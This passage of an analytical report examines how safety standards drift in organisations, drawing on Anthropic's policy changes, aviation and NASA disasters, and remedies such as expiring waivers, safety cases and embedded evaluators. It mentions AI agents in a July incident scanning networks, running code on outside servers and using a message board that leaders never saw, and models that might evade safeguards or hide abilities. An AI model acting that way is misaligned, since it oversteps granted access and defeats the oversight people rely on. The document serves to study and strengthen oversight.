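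Competition was part of the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also cited new knowledge about its safety tests, so Barkett's timing test gives no clear answer. But Williams and Freund found that the company had moved some stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic evidently still considers those measures necessary for safety. That fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on normalization, in which the company would have come to see the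 weaker standard as good enough.

The five questions give a mixed result. Anthropic had written down when it could lower its safeguards, but it changed those conditions over time. According to Williams and Freund, the policy's first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy without invoking that clause. Karnofsky had considered keeping the clause in reserve, but he thought using it at the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of future safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead, so in less than two and a half years the emergency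 exception had become close to the normal rule.

Anthropic openly compared the new policy with its original aims, and few companies explain a retreat in such detail. But most of its evidence concerned whether the old commitment was practical, not whether future models would be less dangerous. It is not publicly known whether anyone inside the company could have blocked the change. Anthropic has also tightened its safeguards, in May 2025, without being certain that a model needed them, which counts in its favour. It has since revised the new policy three times, in versions 3.1 to 3.3, and its website lists these versions with marked-up copies that show the changes. None of this shows whether Anthropic would stop when stopping was expensive. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

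On the evidence so far, dropping the commitment was drift in the strict sense, because Anthropic moved away from its original baseline without new evidence that doing so was safe. The company argues that pausing alone could be more dangerous, since less careful developers might take the lead. That may be true, but it is a prediction about rivals that Anthropic has not tested.

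## Which organizational signals mark drift before an incident?

A drift signal is something in an organization's decisions or records that indicates drift before anyone is harmed. Judging a decision as closely as critics judged Anthropic's new policy takes a lot of reading and argument, and a company that widens an AI agent's permissions every few weeks is unlikely to do that each time. Counting signals takes less work, but they may appear just as often in organizations that are doing nothing wrong. The best evidence on both points comes from aviation, where recorders capture what crews do on each flight.

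### The crash at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This lock holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still in the wind, and it also stops the pilots from lifting the nose. They would have discovered the mistake if they had followed the checklist, which requires a pilot to move each control fully in both directions after starting the engines to check that nothing is stuck. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reports that the crew skipped this check that night and had not completed it before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

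The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the recorder's data for each takeoff. The crew did at least part of the control check before 8 of the first 14 recorded takeoffs, but before only 10 of the next 162. The contrast is smaller when the list is split in half, with 13 full or partial checks in the first 88 takeoffs and 5 in the last 88. The crew did the full check only twice, at takeoffs 3 and 14. An alarm set to go off after 20 takeoffs in a row without a full check would have gone off at takeoff 34, which was 142 takeoffs before the crash.

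The habit probably predates the recording, because both pilots had been flying this jet for about seven years. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them a few times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete check before each flight. That suggests he was once more thorough, although he may have been more careful with a stranger. The NTSB thought "procedural drift" had likely played a role. People who repeat a check for years without finding a fault tend to see it as less important and start to skip it. These two pilots also flew almost entirely with each other, so no newcomer was there to notice the omission. Large airlines keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, which makes it harder for a pair to develop its own habits.

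The company's safety measures missed the problem. It passed outside audits in 2010 and 2012. The auditor in 2012 credited it with an effective safety system but had not watched a flight, because none was scheduled during the visit. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedure, was one of the two pilots. The company's own scoring method would have rated the final flight as low risk. A recorder on the aircraft held the evidence, but the company had no program for analysing it.

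Skipping the check did no harm as long as the pilots remembered to release the gust lock. As a second safeguard, the lock was meant to keep the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees, too little for the jet to pick up speed, but investigators found that on nine other G-IVs they moved three to four times as far with the lock on. To show that the design met the rules, Gulfstream had reviewed engineering drawings without running a working test. After the pilots noticed the lock, they still had about 11 seconds in which they could have stopped on the pavement. The skipped check was therefore one cause among several, and the crew might have gone on skipping it for years without an accident.

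### How many other crews skipped it?

The NTSB had no data on how common the omission was, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check before 15.62% of these flights and none of it before 2.03%, for a total of 25,381 flights without a complete check.

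The true rate may have been higher, because all the data came from operators that monitor their flights. Only about 1% of business operators did so at the time, and they are probably more careful than average. On the other hand, manufacturers describe the check in different ways, so some crews may have thought their manual required only a partial check. The reasons remain unknown because the flight data were anonymous, as the magazine Flying points out, but operators might not have shared the data without anonymity.

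The crash had little lasting effect on how crews carried out the checks. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after it, but had risen again to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66% up to the release of the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months afterwards.

Crashes of business jets are rare, so almost all of those 25,381 flights must have ended safely. An incomplete check is therefore nearly always a false alarm if it is treated as a prediction of a crash. Airlines can't use departures from procedure to identify which crews to worry about either, because the departures are too common. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, in which 49% of crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once. Airline crews also continue 97% of unstable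 approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up to land, although most airlines tell them to break off.

But the NTSB also examined ten takeoff accidents from 1978 to 1990 and found that skipped or poorly performed checklists had helped cause six of them. Even when no accident follows, an incomplete check shows that a safeguard is not working. Talking to the crew about incomplete checks can be worthwhile even if thousands of them lead to no accident, but grounding the aircraft would make sense only if they led to accidents far more often.

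The number of false alarms also depends on where an organization sets the threshold. The Bedford crew skipped the check entirely before 158 of 176 takeoffs, or 90%. If the 379 aircraft in the NBAA study flew equally often, no more than eight could have matched that rate, because the overall rate of skipped checks was only 2.03%. As many as 67 could have matched the crew's rate of incomplete checks. The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford crew might not be unusual. The later figures suggest that many crews cut the check short but few skipped it almost every time, although the two datasets may not define a partial check the same way.

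### From patterns to things an auditor can count

The Bedford data measure a single habit. For a broader list, the best starting point is the work of David Woods, a specialist in human error and safety at Ohio State University. In a statement for a U.S. Senate hearing in 2003, he drew five patterns from the findings of the *Columbia* investigation:

- Defences eroded under production pressure.
- NASA took past success as a reason for confidence.
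- It divided up its problem-solving so that nobody saw the whole picture.
- It did not revise its judgments as new evidence came in.
- Communication broke down at the boundaries between its units.

Woods, in *How to Design a Safety Organization*, adds that an earlier inquiry into failed Mars missions reached a similar diagnosis. Pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", combined with poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, had led managers to accept increasingly risky decisions without meaning to. Organizational signals can supply some of that missing feedback.

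Sedlar and colleagues sorted the findings of the 33 studies they reviewed under seven headings: growing used to risk, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, the lack of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. Production pressure featured in 11 of the 14 healthcare studies, but growing used to risk featured in only 3 of them, compared with 8 of the 9 studies on energy and process industries. One possible reason is that hospital staff often cut corners to help patients sooner, which they can do even if the danger seems as great to them as before. Surveying staff about how safe they feel could therefore miss drift that counting skipped steps would find.

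Auditors cannot measure culture or confidence directly, but they can find evidence of both in an organization's records. The ten signals in this table draw on Woods's patterns, the review by Sedlar and colleagues, and the cases of NASA, OpenAI, Claude Code and the robotaxi companies. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Signal | What to count | Where the record lies |
|---|---|---|
| Open or renewed waivers | Waivers in force, their age, and how often managers have renewed them | Waiver or risk register |
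| Anomalies reclassified as routine | Downgrades with no new test or analysis behind them | Change history of the problem-tracking system |
| Reviews that never refuse | Refusals, delays and withdrawn proposals, as a share of all proposals | Review minutes |
| Expansion dates fixed before the evidence is in | Days between announcing a date and finishing the deciding test | Product plans, contracts, test reports |
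| Approval rates near 100% with falling review time | Share of requests approved, and the typical time per decision | The agent's permission log |
| Required checks left out | Share of runs with a complete check | Flight recorders, cabin cameras, software logs |
| Repeated failures of the same fix | Recurrences after a declared repair, per mile or per task | Incident reports, recall filings, release notes |
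| Fewer reports without fewer faults | Reported anomalies, compared with faults that inspectors find | Problem-tracking system and repair records |
| Doubters asked to prove danger | Objections that met a demand for proof of harm | Meeting notes and message threads |
| Reports that stop below the deciders | The highest level that each serious warning reached, and when | Incident tickets, distribution lists, briefing packs |

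Outsiders can see very few of these records apart from robotaxi companies' crash reports and recalls. Waiver registers, review minutes and most logs of what people approve for their agents stay inside the company, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

### Signals in official decisions

Waivers are the easiest signal to count. NASA's booster manager waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row while the joint stayed the same. A long-running waiver doesn't always indicate drift, because a permanent fix may take years to design and sometimes the requirement was wrong. An auditor should ask whether work on the fix is advancing and how each waiver ends. Marshall's staff marked the joint problem closed five days before *Challenger* launched, so a count of open problems would have fallen just before the disaster.

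Reclassified anomalies are harder to find, because the new label usually replaces the old one. Sedlar and colleagues quote a manager responsible for the boosters, who explained after the *Challenger* accident that NASA had come to accept and expect O-ring erosion, so "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". Managers treated the foam strike of October 2002 similarly when they classified it as an "action". Downgrading a problem is legitimate if engineers have found its cause and shown that the problem is harmless, and there should then be a test or analysis dated before the change. If there were only more flights between the two labels, the change was drift.

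A long run of approvals can be a sign of drift, as when NASA's reviewers approved flight after flight despite O-ring damage. But a board that approves everything may still be doing its job if teams delay proposals until they are ready or withdraw them after a difficult early question, so the count should include delays and withdrawals. A short run is also weak evidence. A careful board that refuses one proposal in ten would still approve six in a row 53% of the time and 20 in a row 12% of the time. The chance falls to 1% only at about 44 in a row. Few organizations review that many major changes, so for them this signal is most useful alongside others.

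One sign of drift is that bad results cannot delay an expansion. *Columbia* launched before the explanation of the October foam loss was due. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a warning about weak monitoring by pointing to their release schedule. Companies often have good reasons to set a date early, since they have to hire staff, sign contracts and tell customers, so an early date alone does not show drift. An auditor could count how many past expansions were delayed by a failed test. If there were none, the tests might all have gone well, so the auditor would also need to read the results.

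### Signals in daily work and repairs

A high approval rate like Claude Code's is ambiguous by itself, but timing helps show whether people are being careless. If the typical decision time drops from 30 seconds to 2 while the requests stay as long and complicated as before, people are probably not reading them. However, reviewers also get faster with practice, and a better-designed prompt takes less time to read. Staff who know someone is timing them can also wait before they click. A more direct test is to plant a dangerous request now and then and see whether anyone stops it, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

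These figures are worth checking when a company adds a safeguard. Sedlar and colleagues found that when designers add a protective measure as a backup, people may treat it as a solution to the problem and drop older precautions. A company that adds an automatic reviewer could compare how closely people read the agent's requests before and after the change.

Skipped checks are a strong signal of drift when a machine records them, because nobody has to rely on people's own accounts. The record is useful only if someone looks at it, and Uber rarely reviewed its footage of test drivers. The usual innocent explanation for a skipped check is that the procedure doesn't fit the work. Sedlar and colleagues describe hospitals where staff washed their hands less because the stations were inconveniently placed, or skipped scanning a medicine because the barcode reader had failed and the patient needed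 the dose on time. Staff are less to blame in such cases, but patients still lose the protection the procedure was meant to give them.

The most visible signal of drift in the robotaxi cases is the same fix failing repeatedly. A raw count of these failures can mislead, because a growing fleet will encounter more construction zones even if each car handles them better. The count therefore needs a denominator, such as the number of closures the cars passed, which Waymo has not published. A second failure may also have a different cause from the first, or be found only because the company has started looking harder. Koopman asks whether Waymo even reports its quick fixes to NHTSA.

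He also wonders whether such faults have become harder to fix since a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles most of the work between the sensors and the steering. If so, the failures would reflect a limit of the technology more than carelessness, but the company would still have reason to keep its cars away from the hazard until it had a working fix.

A drop in reported anomalies is a warning if inspectors keep finding as many faults as before, as they did in NASA's booster joints. But reports can also fall because they are hard to file. Sedlar and colleagues describe a hospital where the online reporting system was so awkward and slow that staff stopped recording common problems. Alarms also become less informative when they are frequent. On some rail journeys, drivers routinely run under caution signals from start to finish, so a caution signal no longer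 indicates anything unusual.

### Signals in the treatment of warnings

Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted to the people who want caution, as it did the night before the *Challenger* launch. Their evidence is about competition across the industry. Records of particular meetings would test the claim better because they would show what happened when someone objected.

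One signal of drift is that objectors have to prove harm, while the people who want to go ahead don't have to prove safety. Asking objectors for evidence is reasonable in itself, since an organization can't stop for every imagined disaster. An auditor can check for the imbalance by finding objections that the available data couldn't settle either way. If the organization went ahead in nearly all of those cases, it was resolving doubt in favour of expansion.

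Tracing how far warnings travel takes more work. The auditor has to sample reports that their writers considered serious, find out who received each one and when, and compare the recipients with the people who made the decision. News of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders handling OpenAI's July incident. NASA headquarters did receive a briefing on O-ring damage that occurred in the cold, but the briefing left out the temperature, so the auditor also has to compare each original report with the version that reached senior leaders.

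Some filtering is necessary because leaders cannot read everything, and most warnings that stop lower down were probably minor. The auditor should choose the sample before anyone knows which warnings were right, so that hindsight does not bias the count. This also gives the auditor a fair idea of how many warnings fail to reach leaders in an ordinary month.

### A refund agent's rising limit

To see how the signals can build up, suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can pay out up to $50 by itself, and for anything larger it makes a recommendation that a person has to approve. The shop's written standard says that before each increase in the limit, staff must check 300 of the agent's recommendations in the next price range and find no more than three mistakes. Over the next 18 months, managers hold six reviews and raise the limit by 50% each time.

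| Review | New limit | What the managers saw | Compared with $50 | Signals in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | Staff checked 300 recommendations and found two mistakes | 1.5 times | None |
| 2 | $113 | No complaints; staff were busy, so managers waived the check "this once" | 2.25 times | An open waiver |
| 3 | $169 | No complaints; managers waived the check again | 3.4 times | A renewed waiver; staff now approve 99% of recommendations, in 5 seconds instead of 40 |
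| 4 | $253 | A patch for a "known issue" | 5.1 times | Staff had first logged the issue, customers receiving the same refund twice, as a serious error |
| 5 | $380 | A second patch for the same issue | 7.6 times | The first patch failed; the shop had announced the new limit before anyone tested the second |
| 6 | $570 | Another three months without a large loss | 11.4 times | A fraud analyst's warning stopped at her manager, who asked her to prove that fraud had happened |

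Nobody made the simple comparison with $50. If they had, by the third review the managers would have seen that the limit was about to exceed three times that amount, although the only completed check covered refunds up to $75.

The first review was sound. The waiver at the second departed from the shop's standard, but one missed check in a busy month would alarm few auditors. Someone should have stepped in at the third review, because the managers had renewed the waiver and the staff who handled larger refunds had almost stopped reading the recommendations. Fixing this would have meant checking 300 recommendations. By the sixth review, seven of the ten signals were present. The unbroken run of approvals does not count as an eighth, because a careful board could easily approve six in a row.

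Waiting for two signals instead of one reduces false alarms, though by less than it may seem. Suppose each of the two signals at the third review appears in one out of five healthy programs. If they were unrelated, both would appear in one out of 25. But a busy season can cause both a missed check and hurried approvals, so the real figure would probably be between one in 25 and one in five.

The fraud analyst argued that the danger changes as the limit rises. If a fraudster found wording that made the agent pay out and used it 200 times in one night, the shop would lose at most $10,000 under the first limit and nearly $114,000 under the last. A higher limit also gives fraudsters more reason to look for such wording, so a quiet year at lower limits is weak evidence about what will happen at $570. Her manager's request for proof was therefore unreasonable, because there could be no record yet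 of the frauds that the new limit would attract.

The shop could have reached $570 without drifting if staff had completed the check before every increase and the analyst had tested the agent against likely scams at each new amount. The six limits would have been the same, so an auditor who looked only at how fast they rose could not have told the two histories apart.

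## What has stopped or slowed drift?

NASA's case is the hardest test of any remedy, because the agency tried to correct its own drift after *Challenger* but had drifted again by the time it lost *Columbia* 17 years later.

### NASA's reforms and relapse

The presidential commission on *Challenger* recommended a new booster joint. NASA built one with a third O-ring and heaters, and it never failed in the 110 shuttle flights that followed. The commission also recommended a new safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA, have authority over safety work throughout the agency, and be independent of the programs it checked. NASA created the office and moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters.

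The organizational changes did not last as well as the joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of the new office never got the direct authority the commission had asked for. Safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they checked. In 1996 NASA moved control of the shuttle back to Johnson. The program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade. NASA handed much of the daily work to a contractor and inspected less of it directly. When managers discussed the foam strike in 2003, safety representatives were present but passive. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* accident.

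Most of these retreats came during a run of 87 safe flights, when cutting a safety inspector's job looked like ordinary thrift.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, not just a stronger version of the same office. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body allowed to grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Managers under pressure to fly could therefore no longer relabel a foam strike as an "action".

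In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against the second shuttle launch after the loss of *Columbia*, because they worried that foam could still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Their objection reached the person making the decision, unlike the O-ring warning in 1986. But someone responsible for the schedule could override their votes, and they had no power to stop the launch themselves.

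The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without another disaster, but that is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two of the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 68%.

No study has yet shown that any remedy prevents drift in an organization that builds AI. Barkett and colleagues recommend several but describe their contribution as mainly conceptual. The evidence for these remedies comes from older industries, and the versions that AI companies adopted in 2026 are only months old.

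### Waivers that expire

At the time of the *Columbia* accident, NASA had 3,233 waivers in force for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The investigation board found that more than a third of them had gone unreviewed for ten years. Expiry dates would have forced someone to review them. If a waiver lapses after six months, the requirement applies again unless somebody argues for an extension, so a busy or forgetful organization ends up with the stricter rule.

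An expiry date is not enough by itself. The booster manager's waivers in 1985 covered one flight each, and he renewed them every time. The number of waivers also matters. Reviewing 3,233 waivers once a year would mean about 13 every working day, and reviewers with that workload would soon sign without reading. Expiry probably works only if there are few waivers and each renewal requires something new, such as a test result, progress on the permanent fix, or the signature of someone more senior.

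The same idea could apply to the broad allow-rules that Claude Code users write for their agents. If a rule expired after a week, a user who approved it while tired would not be granting permanent permission. But expiry would also bring back some of the prompts that caused the fatigue, so a narrow rule that lasts a long time may be safer than a broad one that needs constant renewal.

### Keeping the original baseline in view

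The Columbia board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers the systems that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency. The Navy certifies each submarine against written requirements and audits it again later. The board noted that NASA's requirements were also clear but much easier to waive.

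The Navy's record is the best evidence that an organization can hold a standard for decades. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of the improvement. The Navy also teaches its staff why the rules exist. They study the loss of the *Thresher*, and by 2003 the Navy's nuclear reactor program had taught more than 5,000 people about the *Challenger* accident.

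AI companies could start by listing the original, current and proposed limits in every proposal to widen a system's autonomy. Current documents tend to compare only with the previous version. The opening chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company's safety policy had changed since the previous risk report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rose from "very low" to "low" between the two reports. That disclosure is useful, but a reader who wants to see all the changes since 2023 has to piece them together from older documents.

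This remedy takes little effort, but people can easily learn to ignore it. If the first limit was a cautious guess, every later proposal will exceed it by a wide margin, and people will stop being alarmed by the comparison. An organization with good evidence for a looser limit should record it next to the original figure, so that reviewers can see how much of the difference the evidence justifies.

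### Evidence before each step

Barkett and colleagues object to staged releases in which the next stage goes ahead unless someone proves there is a problem. They want the developer to produce positive evidence of safety before each stage, and new evidence for each more capable generation of models. Earlier releases without an accident would count as precedent but would not prove that the next stage is safe.

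OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says the company has now introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

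These reviews address the weakness in the July restart, when work resumed even though nobody had shown that the repair was sufficient. How much they help will depend on whether they can delay a model when the evidence is poor.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, when they were supposed to test that record. They had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left many of the hazards they listed unresolved.

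A safety case for an AI model could fail in the same way if the team that wants to train the model writes it to support a decision already made. One defence is to pay a separate team to attack the argument. Barkett and colleagues suggest another, the pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that the project has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure.

### Who can stop the work, and how fast

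After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rewrote its rules for responding to alerts. Its monitoring now automatically pages researchers and security engineers when it flags a model's action as misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This makes pausing the default when responders are uncertain, whereas the *Challenger* launch went ahead despite uncertainty the night before.

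Stopping a research job has also become faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company trains models offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A responder may thus take about 50 times as long to decide as the system takes to carry out the decision. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the model has already done. In July the agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and some of that code could have kept running after the agents stopped.

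The 30-minute rule leaves room for interpretation, and drift would probably start there. The rule applies only to alerts in the most severe category, which someone has to define. Responders also have to agree on what "false" means. The alert on June 27 was accurate, because agents were scanning the network. But if responders may dismiss an alert because such behaviour is normal in a hacking test, they could have cleared that one in a few minutes. Frequent false alarms would also make them quicker to dismiss later alerts. Planted alerts would show whether this was happening.

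The company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. That would take the decision away from a person who might be tempted to wait another ten minutes. But each mistaken shutdown would waste expensive computing time, which would give the people who set the trigger a reason to make it less sensitive.

Whom the responder answers to also matters more than speed. Barkett and colleagues argue that the authority to halt should be separate from the authority to ship, and that managers under pressure to release a product should not be able to overrule a halt. They also want companies to document each safety objection and answer it in writing. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but has not said publicly whether those people are independent of the teams with release deadlines.

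The decision to restart a system needs to be as independent as the decision to stop it. Almost anyone will agree to pause a system that has just crashed, as OpenAI did on July 4, but pressure to restart builds while expensive work stands idle. California's arrangement with Waymo is stronger in this respect, because the DMV decides when the cars may return to freeways and loses no fares while they wait. However, an outside authority may step in late. The DMV acted only after Waymo's cars had been entering construction zones for months.

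### Reporting without blame

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

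The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and removes names before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

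This kind of system counters structural secrecy by letting warnings bypass the reporter's own managers. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault version for AI. It might have alerted OpenAI's incident leaders, and other companies testing similar agents, to the agents' message board.

Aviation has collected a great many reports this way, but it is hard to prove how many accidents they have prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common a mistake is. The system can get worse without anyone noticing if people start to feel that filing a report has dealt with the problem, or if reports arrive faster than analysts can read them. An organization should therefore track how many reports led to a change, as well as how many it received.

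A no-fault system should protect employees who report faults from blame, but it should still allow prosecution of companies that hide them, as Cruise did when it gave the government a false report.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look for drift that employees no longer notice, if they have enough access and are free to report what they find. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

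In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' arrangements differ from each other and from the NTSB's transport accident investigations, which Barkett and colleagues present as a model.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in its earlier review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Only with Anthropic's consent | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
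| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto | Redact non-public information, though METR may disclose that it did |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed for each | They publish independently | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| NTSB | Investigations independent of industry and the FAA | It publishes its findings in full | No say in the findings |

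The absence of a veto is a real gain. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. But the power to redact can matter nearly as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster, a legitimate concern because the evidence was about how AI speeds up research. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

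OpenAI's right to request delays could matter because a finding about one model is much less useful if it appears after the company has released the next one.

Some critics expect little from either arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

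That criticism is right about authority, since an assessor who can only publish cannot halt a training run. The social ties are also the most likely reason for this remedy to weaken over time, because assessors who share an office with a work group for years may come to share its sense of what is normal. Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the regulator had a similar but stronger conflict, since Boeing paid them. Rotating the assessors would help for the same reason that large airlines keep changing which pilots fly together.

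### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find faults even with limited access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

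The review that bears most directly on AI agents is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out on October 20. It was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The published terms allowed Anthropic to veto it, but the company requested only minor changes and redacted nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out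 of the public version, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

A safety margin that depends on limited ability shrinks as models improve, even if nobody relaxes a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to carry it out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

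0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%, or one in 50. To bring it back down, the company would need safeguards that fail about one time in 80 instead of one time in two. A more capable model would probably be better at getting around the safeguards as well, so even this understates the work required.

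Safeguards can look reliable until a model is able to test them seriously, so their record gives little warning of the change. Anthropic acknowledges that its own assessment is limited because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and because models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. The remaining margin is also becoming harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is, models have largely exhausted Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so those tests can no longer show how much a new model has advanced. An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited should therefore expire with that model, like a waiver, and the company should have to make the argument again before it trains or releases the next one.
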